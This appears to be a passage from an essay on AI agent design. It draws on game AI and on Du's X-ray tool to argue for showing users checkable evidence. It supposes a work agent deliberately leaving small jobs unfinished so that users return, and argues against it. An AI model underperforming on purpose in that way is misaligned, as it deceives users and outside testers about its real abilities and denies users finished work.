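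Short signals can still be useful if software produces them from the state they describe, as when a *F.E.A.R.* soldier accurately shouts that he has nowhere to go. For more complex work, Du and colleagues recommend giving users the material an expert would check. Their example is a tool that analyzes X-ray measurements and displays its assumptions, the uncertainty of each fitted value, and plots of how well the fit matches the data. Such a display may be less persuasive than a confident paragraph, but it lets the user check for mistakes.

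Developers also shouldn't weaken an agent to make it more enjoyable. Xu and colleagues suggest that PORTAL could adjust opponents to each player's skill, which makes sense in a game. Dill wants players to enjoy a game enough to spend time with it and buy the sequels. A company that applied the same goal to a work agent might profit from having it leave small jobs unfinished so that users came back. Users and outside testers would have trouble telling this from a real limit on the agent's abilities.

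Practice opponents and tutors are exceptions, as long as their users know the agent is holding back. A spending limit is a different case because its purpose is to prevent harm, even though it makes an agent less able to help. Unlike the waves of attackers in *Warcraft*, it works just as well when the user knows about it.
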